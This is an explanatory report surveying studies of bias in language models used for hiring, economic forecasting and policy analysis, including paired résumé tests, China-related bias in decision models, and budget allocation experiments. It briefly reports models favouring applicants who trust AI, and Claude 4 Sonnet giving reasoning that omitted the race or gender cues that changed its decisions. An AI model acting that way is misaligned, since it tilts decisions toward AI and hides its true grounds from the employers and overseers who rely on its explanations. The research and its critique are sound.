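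A third test also suggests that the cause is not the models' values. In 12 open models, the researchers compared the internal representation of "Artificial Intelligence" with those of phrases such as "the leading academic discipline". AI was closer to these phrases than other fields were on average, and this was equally true of negative phrases such as "the most disappointing academic discipline". Prompts about fields of study seem to bring up AI whether they praise or criticise. Heavy coverage of AI in the training text could cause this, as could raters who reward answers that sound modern, but outsiders cannot check either explanation for the proprietary models.

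### Do economic forecasts lean towards a party?

The political slant that raters see in models' answers could also affect their economic forecasts, but there is hardly any direct evidence. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok. The models wrote scenes set in January 2026 in which, for example, an economist reviewed the data for 2025. Kamala Harris had won the 2024 US election in some scenes, and Donald Trump had won it in others. Across 500 trials per measure, all three models projected better outcomes under Harris, and Grok showed the largest gap.

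A gap like this could reflect a preference for one party. It could equally come from the two candidates' policies, or from published forecasts of their effects that were in the models' training data. The models are old, and nobody can check the gap against outcomes because only one of the two presidencies happened.

Research on human forecasters provides an example of stronger evidence. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert linked participants in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to their political affiliations. Under Republican presidents, Republican-affiliated forecasters predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more GDP growth than Democratic-affiliated ones, and their forecasts became less accurate. The researchers found no such effect for inflation, unemployment or interest rates. The data ran from 1986 to 2023 (Wake Forest University, 2025)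 and covered several presidents from each party.

Nobody can repeat that design with a language model. Developers replace a model long before it has made forecasts under several presidents, and its training data may already include the results for earlier ones. Researchers could instead run a paired test, giving a model the same economic plan under each party's name and comparing the growth forecasts. Any difference would have to come from the label, because the policies would be identical.

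## Which job candidates does a model favour, and on what grounds?

A recruiter might paste forty résumés into a chat window and type "rank these candidates by fit". The instruction doesn't define fit, so the ranking depends on how much weight the model gives a famous employer, whether it counts running a charity shop as management experience, and how it treats eighteen months with no job listed. The recruiter sees only a numbered list, without the judgments behind it.

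Changing only the weight given to each criterion can change how candidates rank. In the example below, Anna has an unbroken career at a little-known company, while Ben has worked for a famous company but has an eighteen-month gap in his career.

| Criterion | Anna | Ben | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 8 | 7 | 50% | 50% |
| Employers | 5 | 9 | 30% | 45% |
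| Unbroken career | 10 | 4 | 20% | 5% |

Anna leads by 7.5 to 7.0 under the first set of weights, and Ben leads by 7.75 to 6.75 under the second. A model doesn't fill in a score sheet unless the prompt asks for one, but its ranking implies weights of this kind.

Ben's 4 for his career gap is also a judgement, because a gap can mean childcare, illness, a failed business or a dismissal, and many résumés don't explain it. A lower score may rest on a prior that people with gaps perform worse, which an employer could partly check against the records of past hires. Ignoring the gap because employers ought not to penalise parents would be a value judgement.

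Written requirements leave room for judgement too. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test for anti-Muslim bias, includes a project manager's job for which a professional certificate "or equivalent" is preferred. The applicant has enough experience but has completed only an employer's internal course, so scores of 3 and 4 out of 5 are both defensible. If a model regularly gives a 4 to applicants with one kind of name and a 3 to applicants with another, it is using the name to decide whether the course counts as equivalent.

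This is the paired test suggested above for economic plans with party labels. Researchers have run it on résumés many times, with conflicting results.

### Names and gender

Economists first used such tests on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, or by 1.6 points after allowing for differences between employers and occupations.

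Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to fourteen models. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer an applicant a phone interview. A second test of thirteen models compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs.

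The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points. A plus sign means the model favoured White or male names, and a minus sign means it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
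| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured White or male names. Its racial gap was about as large as the one among human employers. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap in the other direction, at 3.01 points.

A gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the callback rate. In the 2004 study, a gap of 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks because employers called back only about 6.5% of applicants with Black names. The same gap would matter much less if employers called back 90% of applicants.

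Average gaps also leave out many of the decisions that a name changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these cancelled out in the average. Gao and colleagues had set the randomness to zero, so chance variation between runs should explain little of this. An applicant can apparently lose an interview because of a particular name, for reasons that have little to do with race.

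Other tests have found different preferences. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 résumés for *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real distributions, then randomly assigned names that signalled race and gender. A GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested 320 first names across 40 occupations and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with White female-sounding names, although GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men in a different study.

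### Why the results point in opposite directions

Which candidates a model favours depends partly on how it is asked to assess them. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified candidates for 70 occupations, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time. When they scored each résumé separately, they rated women higher by a negligible amount. When a model has to choose between nearly tied candidates, a preference too small to matter in a score can decide the outcome.

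Most of the models Rozado tested also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt. In a test that always listed the woman first, this tendency would have looked like a preference for women, even though it has nothing to do with gender.

Salary estimates can favour men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The models played either a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert. In both roles, every model's average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Differences by race were less consistent across models.

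The male and female versions differed in wording as well as names. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. In a separate test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same wording. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the regular recruiter, but in only one of the four playing the senior expert. Male-coded wording raised it in all four models in both roles. A large part of the apparent gender gap therefore came from how the résumé described the person.

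A salary estimate is also partly a forecast. Men earn more than women on average, so a model may predict that employers will pay a man more and give him a higher figure. The same model could favour women when asked whom to interview, if that answer depends more on its standards of fairness. However, pay statistics probably do not fully explain the differences in salary estimates. Nghiem and colleagues found that salary recommendations differed by up to 5% between groups, but the models' answers did not consistently match US labour data. An employer who based offers on such estimates would reproduce the gap in new employees' pay, whatever its cause.

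Other details in the prompt can also affect which candidates a model favours. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a simple prompt, where instructions against discrimination kept racial and gender gaps near zero. They then added details that a real prompt might contain, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the prompt used Meta's details and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates for interview at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than White candidates.

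That gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The largest gap in any condition was 12 points, and every gap that the added details produced favoured Black and female candidates. By comparison, Karvonen and Marks put the biases that An and colleagues found at 1% to 2%.

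A demand for the top 10% could have this effect by turning more cases into close calls. The effect of the company's details is harder to explain. Meta's careers page praises diversity, but the gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed every phrase about it, so the models don't seem to have been just responding to the employer's apparent wishes. The prompts left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screening tool would normally have and which might reduce or increase the gaps.

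### Has post-training over-corrected?

Gao and colleagues suggest that pre-training taught models the pro-White pattern in human text and that post-training then moved them past neutral. This could happen if the raters or written principles used in post-training penalise answers that disadvantage Black or female candidates but rarely penalise the reverse. Training would then keep shifting models towards favouring those candidates, with little to stop it once the gap reached zero. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from +2.12 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o mini and −0.14 in GPT-5.4 mini, which fits over-correction followed by improvement.

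Models from eight developers lean in a similar direction, which also fits post-training as a cause, since developers probably share aims in post-training more than details of design. Instructions against discrimination can't be the sole cause. Karvonen and Marks included them in every prompt, but Gao and colleagues' prompt had none, and most of the newer models they tested still leaned towards Black and female names.

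But nobody has tested the explanation directly. The only model from 2023 differed from its successors in training text and design as well as post-training. Model size may matter too, since Llama 3.3 70B had almost no racial gap while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had the largest. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap in favour of women but no significant racial gap, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a single correction affects both. A better test would compare the same model before and after post-training, as Cho and Koshiyama did for optimism.

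Even if the explanation is right, two different assumptions could produce the gap, and the callback decisions would look the same under either. A model might give an applicant extra credit to make up for discrimination elsewhere, which is a value judgement. Or it might infer that someone who achieved the same record despite discrimination is probably more able, which is a prior about ability.

A model's explanations don't help to identify the grounds for its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning contained only ordinary comments on the candidate's experience, with no mention of race or gender.

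### Universities, awards and other clues

A résumé can still suggest a candidate's race after the name is removed. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White and of broadly similar academic standing. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

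The models seem to have treated a candidate's college largely as a clue to race, rather than as a sign of its teaching or location. Their preference for one college over another mostly disappeared when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race and gender, which they had identified from a separate set of texts.

A preference about education is harder to classify as bias, because an employer may reasonably care where an engineer trained. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) varied educational background as well as gender and race, using 40 job descriptions and 12 models, and Karvonen and Marks cite it as evidence of bias by education. But to show that a model gives a university too much weight, a tester would need to know how well that university's graduates do the job compared with others who have similar records.

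Some clues count against a candidate even when they describe an achievement. In one study that Keita and colleagues review, GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower after disability-related awards were added. Human employers also discriminate against disabled applicants. A review of field experiments published between 2005 and 2020 found that this discrimination was at least as severe as discrimination against applicants from ethnic minorities.

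Including a name on a résumé can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. A Claude model scored a well-qualified HR candidate higher with a man's or a woman's name than with none, while some other models scored named candidates lower. A standard paired test would miss this effect because both résumés have names. The effect matters to an employer who hides names for some applicants but not others, or who sets a pass mark using named résumés and later removes the names.

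### Political views and trust in AI

A line about volunteering or personal interests can reveal much more about a candidate's beliefs than a name does. The evidence on party affiliation is old. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes an audit of a 2023 version of ChatGPT in which political affiliation and pregnancy affected résumé screening but race and gender did not. Another audit of the same version found extensive racial and gender bias. Because the results for race and gender conflict, the result for political affiliation also needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

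Religion has received less attention than race. Keita and colleagues note that studies of language models seldom include Arab applicants or applicants from countries with large Muslim populations, although field experiments have found that human employers discriminate against both.

Models do seem to favour candidates who express trust in AI. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that models screening résumés preferred them to equally qualified candidates who did not. This resembles the tendency to recommend AI as a career or an investment, but here the model is judging a person's attitude. That attitude may be relevant to a job working with AI tools, but it is much less relevant to a seat on a board that has to decide how far to rely on them. The paper also reports that such screening could fill decision-making bodies with people who trust AI, and so affect what those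 bodies delegate to it. Prompts that told the model to rely on job-related evidence reduced the preference, but some over-corrected.

### Decision models built on Chinese foundations

Political screening is harder to notice in a newer kind of product called a *decision model*. This is a language model adapted to choose between fixed options and give each a probability, such as 70% for "interview" and 30% for "reject". It writes no explanation, and other software can act on its answer immediately. Many suppliers build these models on Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download.

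In November 2026, Max Balafoutis, Alex Colville and Shelly Shih published a report on decision models in The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. According to IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026), they found that models with a Chinese foundation tended not to choose job candidates whose personal interests included support for Xinjiang's independence. The models were also likely to remove jokes about President Xi Jinping when moderating a discussion board. The bias appeared even in products from Western companies.

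The news agency's account gives no sample sizes or rates, so it doesn't show how large the effect on candidates was. It also doesn't mention a comparison with other independence movements. A model might mark down any applicant who lists a separatist cause, treating divisive politics on a résumé as a sign of poor judgement. A tester could check this by giving the same candidate an interest in independence for Xinjiang, Catalonia or Scotland in turn. If only Xinjiang lowered the probability of an interview, and only in models with a Chinese foundation, the political explanation would be much stronger.

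*Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) describes a test with such controls, though it concerned blocking requests, not hiring. Hirundo, the company that ran the test, sells a method of removing the bias, so it has an interest in finding it. It wrote 496 pairs of requests, each with one about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere, and measured how much more each decision model leaned towards restricting the one about China. On a 100-point scale, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 23.1 for 17 models built on Qwen. It was −0.2 for OpenAI's decision model and 5.1 for Google's.

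OpenAI's result suggests that the Chinese requests weren't simply more harmful than their counterparts. Hirundo concludes that the bias comes from Qwen and not from the suppliers' own training data. Updating the Qwen part of each model did reduce the gap by 46% to 82%, except in the one model that had almost no gap to begin with. But the suppliers' own work seems to matter too. Two of the models use the same small version of Qwen, yet one had a gap of 1.3 points and the other 11.0. Among the models built on a much larger version, the gaps ranged from 10.1 to 23.1 points.

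Testing a model is therefore more informative than knowing its country of origin. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models and found that some Chinese models do criticise the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described extensive documentation. Qwen models may be less impartial about China. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures how evenly models treat the countries in international conflicts, found that two Qwen3.5 models were more uneven in cases involving China than in other cases, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. The difference for other models was at most about 0.5 points.

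It is easier to guess why a model's assessments tilt on Chinese politics than why they differ between names. Companies in China have to follow content rules that cover political topics, and a model that has learned to avoid certain subjects in chat may treat them as warning signs when it assesses a person. If so, an applicant who supports independence could lose an interview because of a restriction designed for chat, even if the model does not predict that they would do the job worse.

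Decision models already screen job applicants. IANS reports that a British recruitment start-up uses one called Jev, from the San Francisco company TypeSafe, and expects to save $500,000 a year. TypeSafe's chief executive said that a quarter of the Fortune 500 were using Jev two weeks after its launch.

### Résumés in the model's own style

Many applicants now use a chatbot to write their résumés, and the employer may use the same one to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the content was of similar quality. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés.

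A model can favour résumés written in its own style without holding any belief about the candidates. It tends to assign high probability to its own phrasing, and training has rewarded it for writing that way, so it may rate a résumé in the same style as better written. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) also examines changes in presentation that leave the candidate's competence the same. Gendered adjectives, another feature of presentation, had an effect in the study by Keita and colleagues.

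Style can still be relevant when the job involves writing. For most other jobs, such as managing a warehouse, the recruiter gets a ranking that partly reflects which chatbot each applicant uses. The model's preference for its own style could also be mistaken for a preference about people. If younger applicants use the employer's model more often, they'll do better on average, and a test that compares only age groups would suggest that the model favours youth. Rewriting every résumé in the same way before scoring would help to separate the effect of style from the effect of age.

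### Stereotypes learned on the job

The preferences described so far were present before the model saw any applicants, but a model can also develop new ones when it receives feedback on its choices. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), an article on the news site Gizmodo, describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. Fifteen models played a hiring game that people had played in an earlier study. The player assigns candidates to jobs and then learns whether each assignment succeeded. The candidates belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all candidates are equally likely to succeed in every job.

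The human players formed stereotypes. If a Tufa failed as a doctor, players were unlikely to choose another Tufa as a doctor, and they kept such beliefs well after the game ended. The models stereotyped much more strongly. OpenAI's o3 separated the groups the most, and within a family of models, the newer and larger ones with better reasoning tended to be more biased.

This can happen without any initial prejudice. Suppose every candidate has a 50% chance of success, and the player tries one member of each of the four groups as a doctor. All four results will be the same in only one case out of eight. In the other seven, some groups will succeed and others fail purely by chance. A player who then hires only from the groups that succeeded never tries the others again, so the mistaken belief about them lasts.

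The researchers attribute the result to too little exploration. A model that draws precise conclusions from past results and always picks the apparent best option stops collecting evidence about the others. Because the groups are invented, the model can't have learned opinions about them from its training text, so this is an ordinary statistical error. But the model itself assumes that a candidate's group helps predict how the next candidate will perform, when it could have attributed the failure to bad luck or to that individual.

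The experiment applies to systems that remember how earlier hires turned out. A tool that scores each résumé separately gets no such feedback, but an AI agent that handles a company's recruitment for months might. Its candidates would differ in university, home town and previous employer, and any of these could take the place of Tufa membership in the experiment. Human recruiters run the same risk, but each usually sees only a small share of the applicants, and colleagues who have had different luck can disagree.

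### When many employers use one system

Evidence from real applicants is scarce because few vendors share their data. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, published in May 2026 by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an exception, a study of 3.4 million people who sent 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. One vendor's software had marked each application "recommend" or "do not recommend". The article describes the software as a set of machine-learning models, a category much wider than language models. The results therefore show what automated screening can do, but they don't establish how ChatGPT or Claude would behave.

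To look for discrimination, the researchers used the American "four-fifths rule", which flags a job if one group is recommended at less than 80% of the rate for the most-recommended group. About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the software failed this test for their group. If the software had recommended all groups at equal rates, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

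Pooling all the jobs hid the problem from the researchers. Suppose software recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants for warehouse work, but 20% and 40% for finance work. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, both groups have an overall rate of 40%, even though Black applicants for finance work are half as likely as White ones to be recommended. Averaging across many occupations in a paired test can hide differences in the same way.

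The Stanford figures differ from the recent paired tests, in which most models favoured Black names or neither group, because the two measure different things. The paired résumés were identical apart from the names, while real applicants differ in their schools, employers and career histories. A model could slightly favour Black names and still recommend fewer Black applicants if it puts a lot of weight on famous employers and unbroken careers, and if past discrimination has made those less common among Black applicants. A paired test of names would show no bias against Black applicants in that model. Whether the weights are fair depends on how well they predict job performance, which neither kind of study measured.

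The Stanford researchers also report that the shared software rejected the same people wherever they applied. Suppose that five employers each reject 60% of applicants. If they judge independently, about 8% of the people who apply to all five will receive five rejections, compared with 60% if all five use one system that always gives each person the same verdict. Real cases fall between these extremes because the jobs differ. In the Stanford data, the average person sent only about 1.2 applications, so the finding must come from the minority who applied more than once.

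Human recruiters share prejudices too, as decades of field experiments have shown. But one recruiter's dislike of a career gap affects only the applicants to one company, and a recruiter elsewhere may view the gap differently because she has taken time off herself. A shared model applies the same reading of the gap at every employer that uses it. Applicants may not get a different assessment from an employer that uses another vendor, either, because both vendors' products may be built on the same base model. The 17 decision models in Hirundo's test came from eight suppliers, and all of them were built on Qwen.

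## How do a model's assumptions and priorities affect policy analysis?

Suppose a labour ministry asks a model whether to raise the minimum wage. The rise would give 100,000 workers an extra €1,000 a year each, or €100 million in total, but some workers might lose their jobs. If the model predicts 2,000 lost jobs and treats each one as a loss of €30,000 a year, the cost is €60 million, and the model recommends the rise. If it predicts 4,000 lost jobs, the cost is €120 million, and it recommends against the rise. It also recommends against the rise if it predicts 2,000 lost jobs but treats each one as a loss of €60,000 a year.

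The number of jobs lost is a prediction, but how much a lost job matters compared with higher pay for everyone else is a priority for the minister to set. If a briefing gives only the conclusion that the policy would do more harm than good, the minister can't tell whether the prediction or the priority led to it.

### Predicting what a policy will do

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested whether models predict economic effects more accurately when the results suit one side of politics. They began with 10,490 causal findings from leading economics and finance journals. Four models, without seeing the actual results, labelled what supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. These expectations differed for 1,056 findings. For example, free-market supporters expect a higher minimum wage to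 reduce employment, while supporters of intervention don't. Two economics professors checked 126 of the labels, and each accepted more than 93%.

The published result favoured intervention in 507 of these contested findings, favoured the market in 371 and matched neither side in 178. Twenty models read a short description of each setting and predicted whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed. The table compares their accuracy on the 878 findings where the result matched one of the two sides, with averages for closed (proprietary) and open models.

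| Models | Accuracy when the result favoured intervention | Accuracy when it favoured the market | Gap in points | Lean of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
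| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the result favoured intervention. The two Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate when it favoured the market. The average gap was widest for health care, at 20.2 points, followed by welfare and redistribution at 14.7. It was only 1.0 point for trade, although that figure is based on 38 findings.

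### How much of the gap could come from sensible guessing?

Intervention was the right answer for 57.7% of the 878 findings. The models chose it at nearly the same rate, 59.5%, when their answers matched one of the two sides. A model might have learned from the economics literature roughly how often each side is right. If it guessed at that rate whenever it was unsure, it would score better on findings that favour intervention without preferring intervention.

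Suppose a model knows the answer to some of the findings and guesses the rest, choosing intervention 57.7% of the time. Its guesses are right 57.7% of the time on one set of findings and 42.3% on the other, a difference of 15.4 points. The gap in accuracy is then:

Gap = share of findings guessed × 15.4 points

The success rates of the guesses add up to 100%, so the two accuracies add up to 100% plus the share of findings that the model knows. For the closed models, 72.5% and 64.1% add up to 136.6%, so they would know 36.6% of the findings and guess the other 63.4%. Guessing that many produces a gap of 9.8 points, slightly more than the 8.5 that Lee and colleagues found.

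The calculation is too simple because models could also answer that an effect was absent or mixed, which usually matched neither side. If a tenth of all answers were like this, guessing would produce a gap of 6.7 points. For the open models, guessing would produce a gap of 12.6 points under the simple calculation and 9.5 under the adjusted one, compared with an actual gap of 14.2. Sensible guessing could therefore explain most of the gap, and perhaps all of it in the closed models.

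The direction of a model's errors is a better test of whether it leans toward intervention or the market. A model that guessed at random, picking each side as often as that side is correct, would pick intervention 57.7% of the time. It would be wrong in about 214 of the 371 cases where the market side is correct and about 214 of the 507 where intervention is correct, so its errors would balance. The last column of the table shows the errors that sided with intervention minus those that sided with the market, as a percentage of all errors. The closed models averaged +2.3, which is only about two more errors toward intervention than toward the market in every 100.

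By this measure, some models lean towards intervention, including Qwen 3-8B (+16.9), Grok 3-mini (+14.5) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+10.7). But among the newest models from the four closed developers, GPT-5.2's errors were nearly balanced and the others leaned towards the market. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards the market about as far as Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards intervention. A ministry that expects every model to favour intervention could therefore correct its briefings in the wrong direction.

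Lee and colleagues tested two Qwen models before and after post-training. Before post-training, both had accuracy gaps of 10 to 12 points, but their errors were nearly balanced, at −2.0 and +1.9. Sensible guessing would produce this pattern. After post-training, the gaps grew to 16 and 20 points and the errors leaned towards intervention, at +9.6 and +16.9. The researchers take the earlier gaps as a sign that the lean comes partly from pre-training. But the balanced errors suggest that these models learned the base rate in pre-training and acquired the lean in post-training, though two small models are weak evidence.

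### Harder questions and unreliable answers

Even if findings that favour the market are harder to predict, this seems to explain little of the gap between the two sides. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each finding's difficulty from 1 to 5, then matched 352 findings on each side by difficulty and subject. The average gap across all 20 models narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. The comparison depends on the ratings being sound. GPT-5-mini was itself one of the 20 models, so it might rate a finding as difficult because the result differs from its own prediction.

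Matching left equal numbers of findings on each side, but it doesn't rule out sensible guessing. The models had no information about this balance, so they would have kept guessing in favour of intervention as often as before and made more errors in that direction. The number of models whose errors leaned that way did rise, from 15 to 18.

The test also treats each published result as the truth. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may be selective about which questions they study, and journals about which results they publish. If journals more readily accept studies in which a government programme works, the 57.7% figure overstates how often intervention succeeds. A model that learned from those journals would repeat the exaggeration and score better for it. Many of the results also come from one country or period, so a model may lose marks for rightly doubting that a finding holds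 more widely.

A base-rate guess can be reasonable on average and still mislead a ministry. If 65% of published findings on health care favoured intervention, guessing at that rate could produce a gap of up to 21 points, about as large as the one in the study. But if a minister asks about a particular screening programme and the model has no specific evidence, its answer describes health research in general. It may still read like a summary of studies of that programme.

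### What the model doesn't know about the country

A model is more likely to give a generic answer about a country's politics when its training text contains little about them. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write each bill's official explanatory memorandum. Another model compared the results with the real memoranda. The three best models, GPT-5-chat, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored above 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness, while three Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4.0.

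All six models did well on bills that followed a standard pattern, such as those that put an EU directive into national law. For bills that arose from particular events in Romanian politics, they gave plausible reasons that had no basis in the record. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually found the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local context is a bigger risk to legislators than a stable ideological lean. They didn't measure any such lean, so the comparison is a judgement, and their sample was only 15 bills. The two problems can also combine, because a model without information about why a senator proposed a bill has to infer the most likely reason from its prior.

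### How much weight each effect gets

A tester can study a model's priorities separately from its predictions by putting the predictions in the prompt. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) did this with a conjoint experiment. GPT-4o-mini played a minister or central bank governor deciding on one of five policies, such as a fiscal stimulus or a tax reform. Each prompt listed seven predicted effects of the policy, and each effect could take one of two levels, which gave 128 combinations per policy and 640 scenarios. The model scored each scenario on a scale from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Each scenario was run 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers.

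The table shows how many points the average score fell when an effect was at its worse level instead of its better one. The Gini index measures income inequality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Effect | Worse level against better level | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | A higher rate, against about 5% | 15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution increase, against decrease | 14.5 |
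| Inequality | Gini index rises by 2 points, against falls by 2 | 14.3 |
| Financial stability | Bank stress becomes more likely, against a stable system | 12.7 |
| Public debt | 90% of GDP, against below 60% | 9.0 |
| Inflation | 5%, against about 2% | 7.1 |
| Economic growth | 0.5 points above the forecast, against 2 points above | 2.9 |

Chupilkin describes these priorities as left-of-centre, but the ranking depends on the size chosen for each change. Inflation varied by 3 percentage points and growth by 1.5. Per percentage point, the score changed by about 2.4 for inflation and 2.0 for growth, so the model gave them almost the same weight. If growth had also varied by 3 points, it would have changed the score by about 6, assuming the effect is proportional. The environmental change had no stated size, so the model had to infer one.

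Growth also differed from the other effects. Both of its levels were above the forecast, so the model never evaluated a policy that would shrink the economy, whereas inequality and pollution could either improve or worsen.

The weight on growth is also low because the comparison held the other effects fixed. People value growth largely because it creates jobs and makes debts easier to repay. The prompt listed unemployment and debt separately, so the weight on growth covers only its value beyond its effects on those two. An economist who cares a lot about growth might also give it a low weight in this format.

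No economists, ministers or voters answered the same questions, so the experiment can't show that the model's priorities are to the left of theirs. Most people might also reject a stimulus package that leaves unemployment high, since reducing unemployment is usually its purpose. The model's answers as a central bank governor are harder to explain this way. It put more weight on unemployment (17.5 points), pollution (15.9) and inequality (14.0) than on inflation (12.9), although many real central banks have a legal duty to put stable prices first. The prompt didn't state the bank's duties, so the model had to assume them.

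Four other models scored the stimulus scenarios, and all of them gave unemployment the most weight, though the amount varied widely. High unemployment lowered the score by 12 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No other effect changed Sonnet's score by more than about 10 points. All five models are now old, and each had to answer with a single number and no reasoning.

### Dividing up a social budget

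A model that scores policies one at a time can approve of them all, but dividing a fixed budget forces it to choose. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. Each model did this six times per country, producing 48 budgets in total. The paper compared these with approximate spending shares based on data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

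The models gave much less to pensions than real governments do, and much more to housing and employment. The researchers suggest that models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. The design of the task could also explain the difference in two ways.

The form's 72 budget lines were spread unevenly among the 12 areas. Health had 11 lines, housing and employment had seven each, family had six and pensions had five. The third column below shows what each area would receive if a model gave every line the same amount. The models' pension and housing figures are for Spain, and the pattern in Germany was much the same.

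| Area | Average of the four models | Equal amount per line | Reference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 6.9% | 40–45% |
| Health | 18.6% | 15.3% | 27.5% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 9.7% | 2% |
| Family | 5.9% | 8.3% | 9% |

The models gave housing slightly less than an equal split across the form's lines would. In Spain, GPT-4o gave pensions only 7.9%, close to the 6.9% they would get from an equal split. Much of the models' apparent preference for housing could therefore come from a tendency to spread money evenly across the lines of a form. Repeating the test with one line for housing and seven for pensions would show how much.

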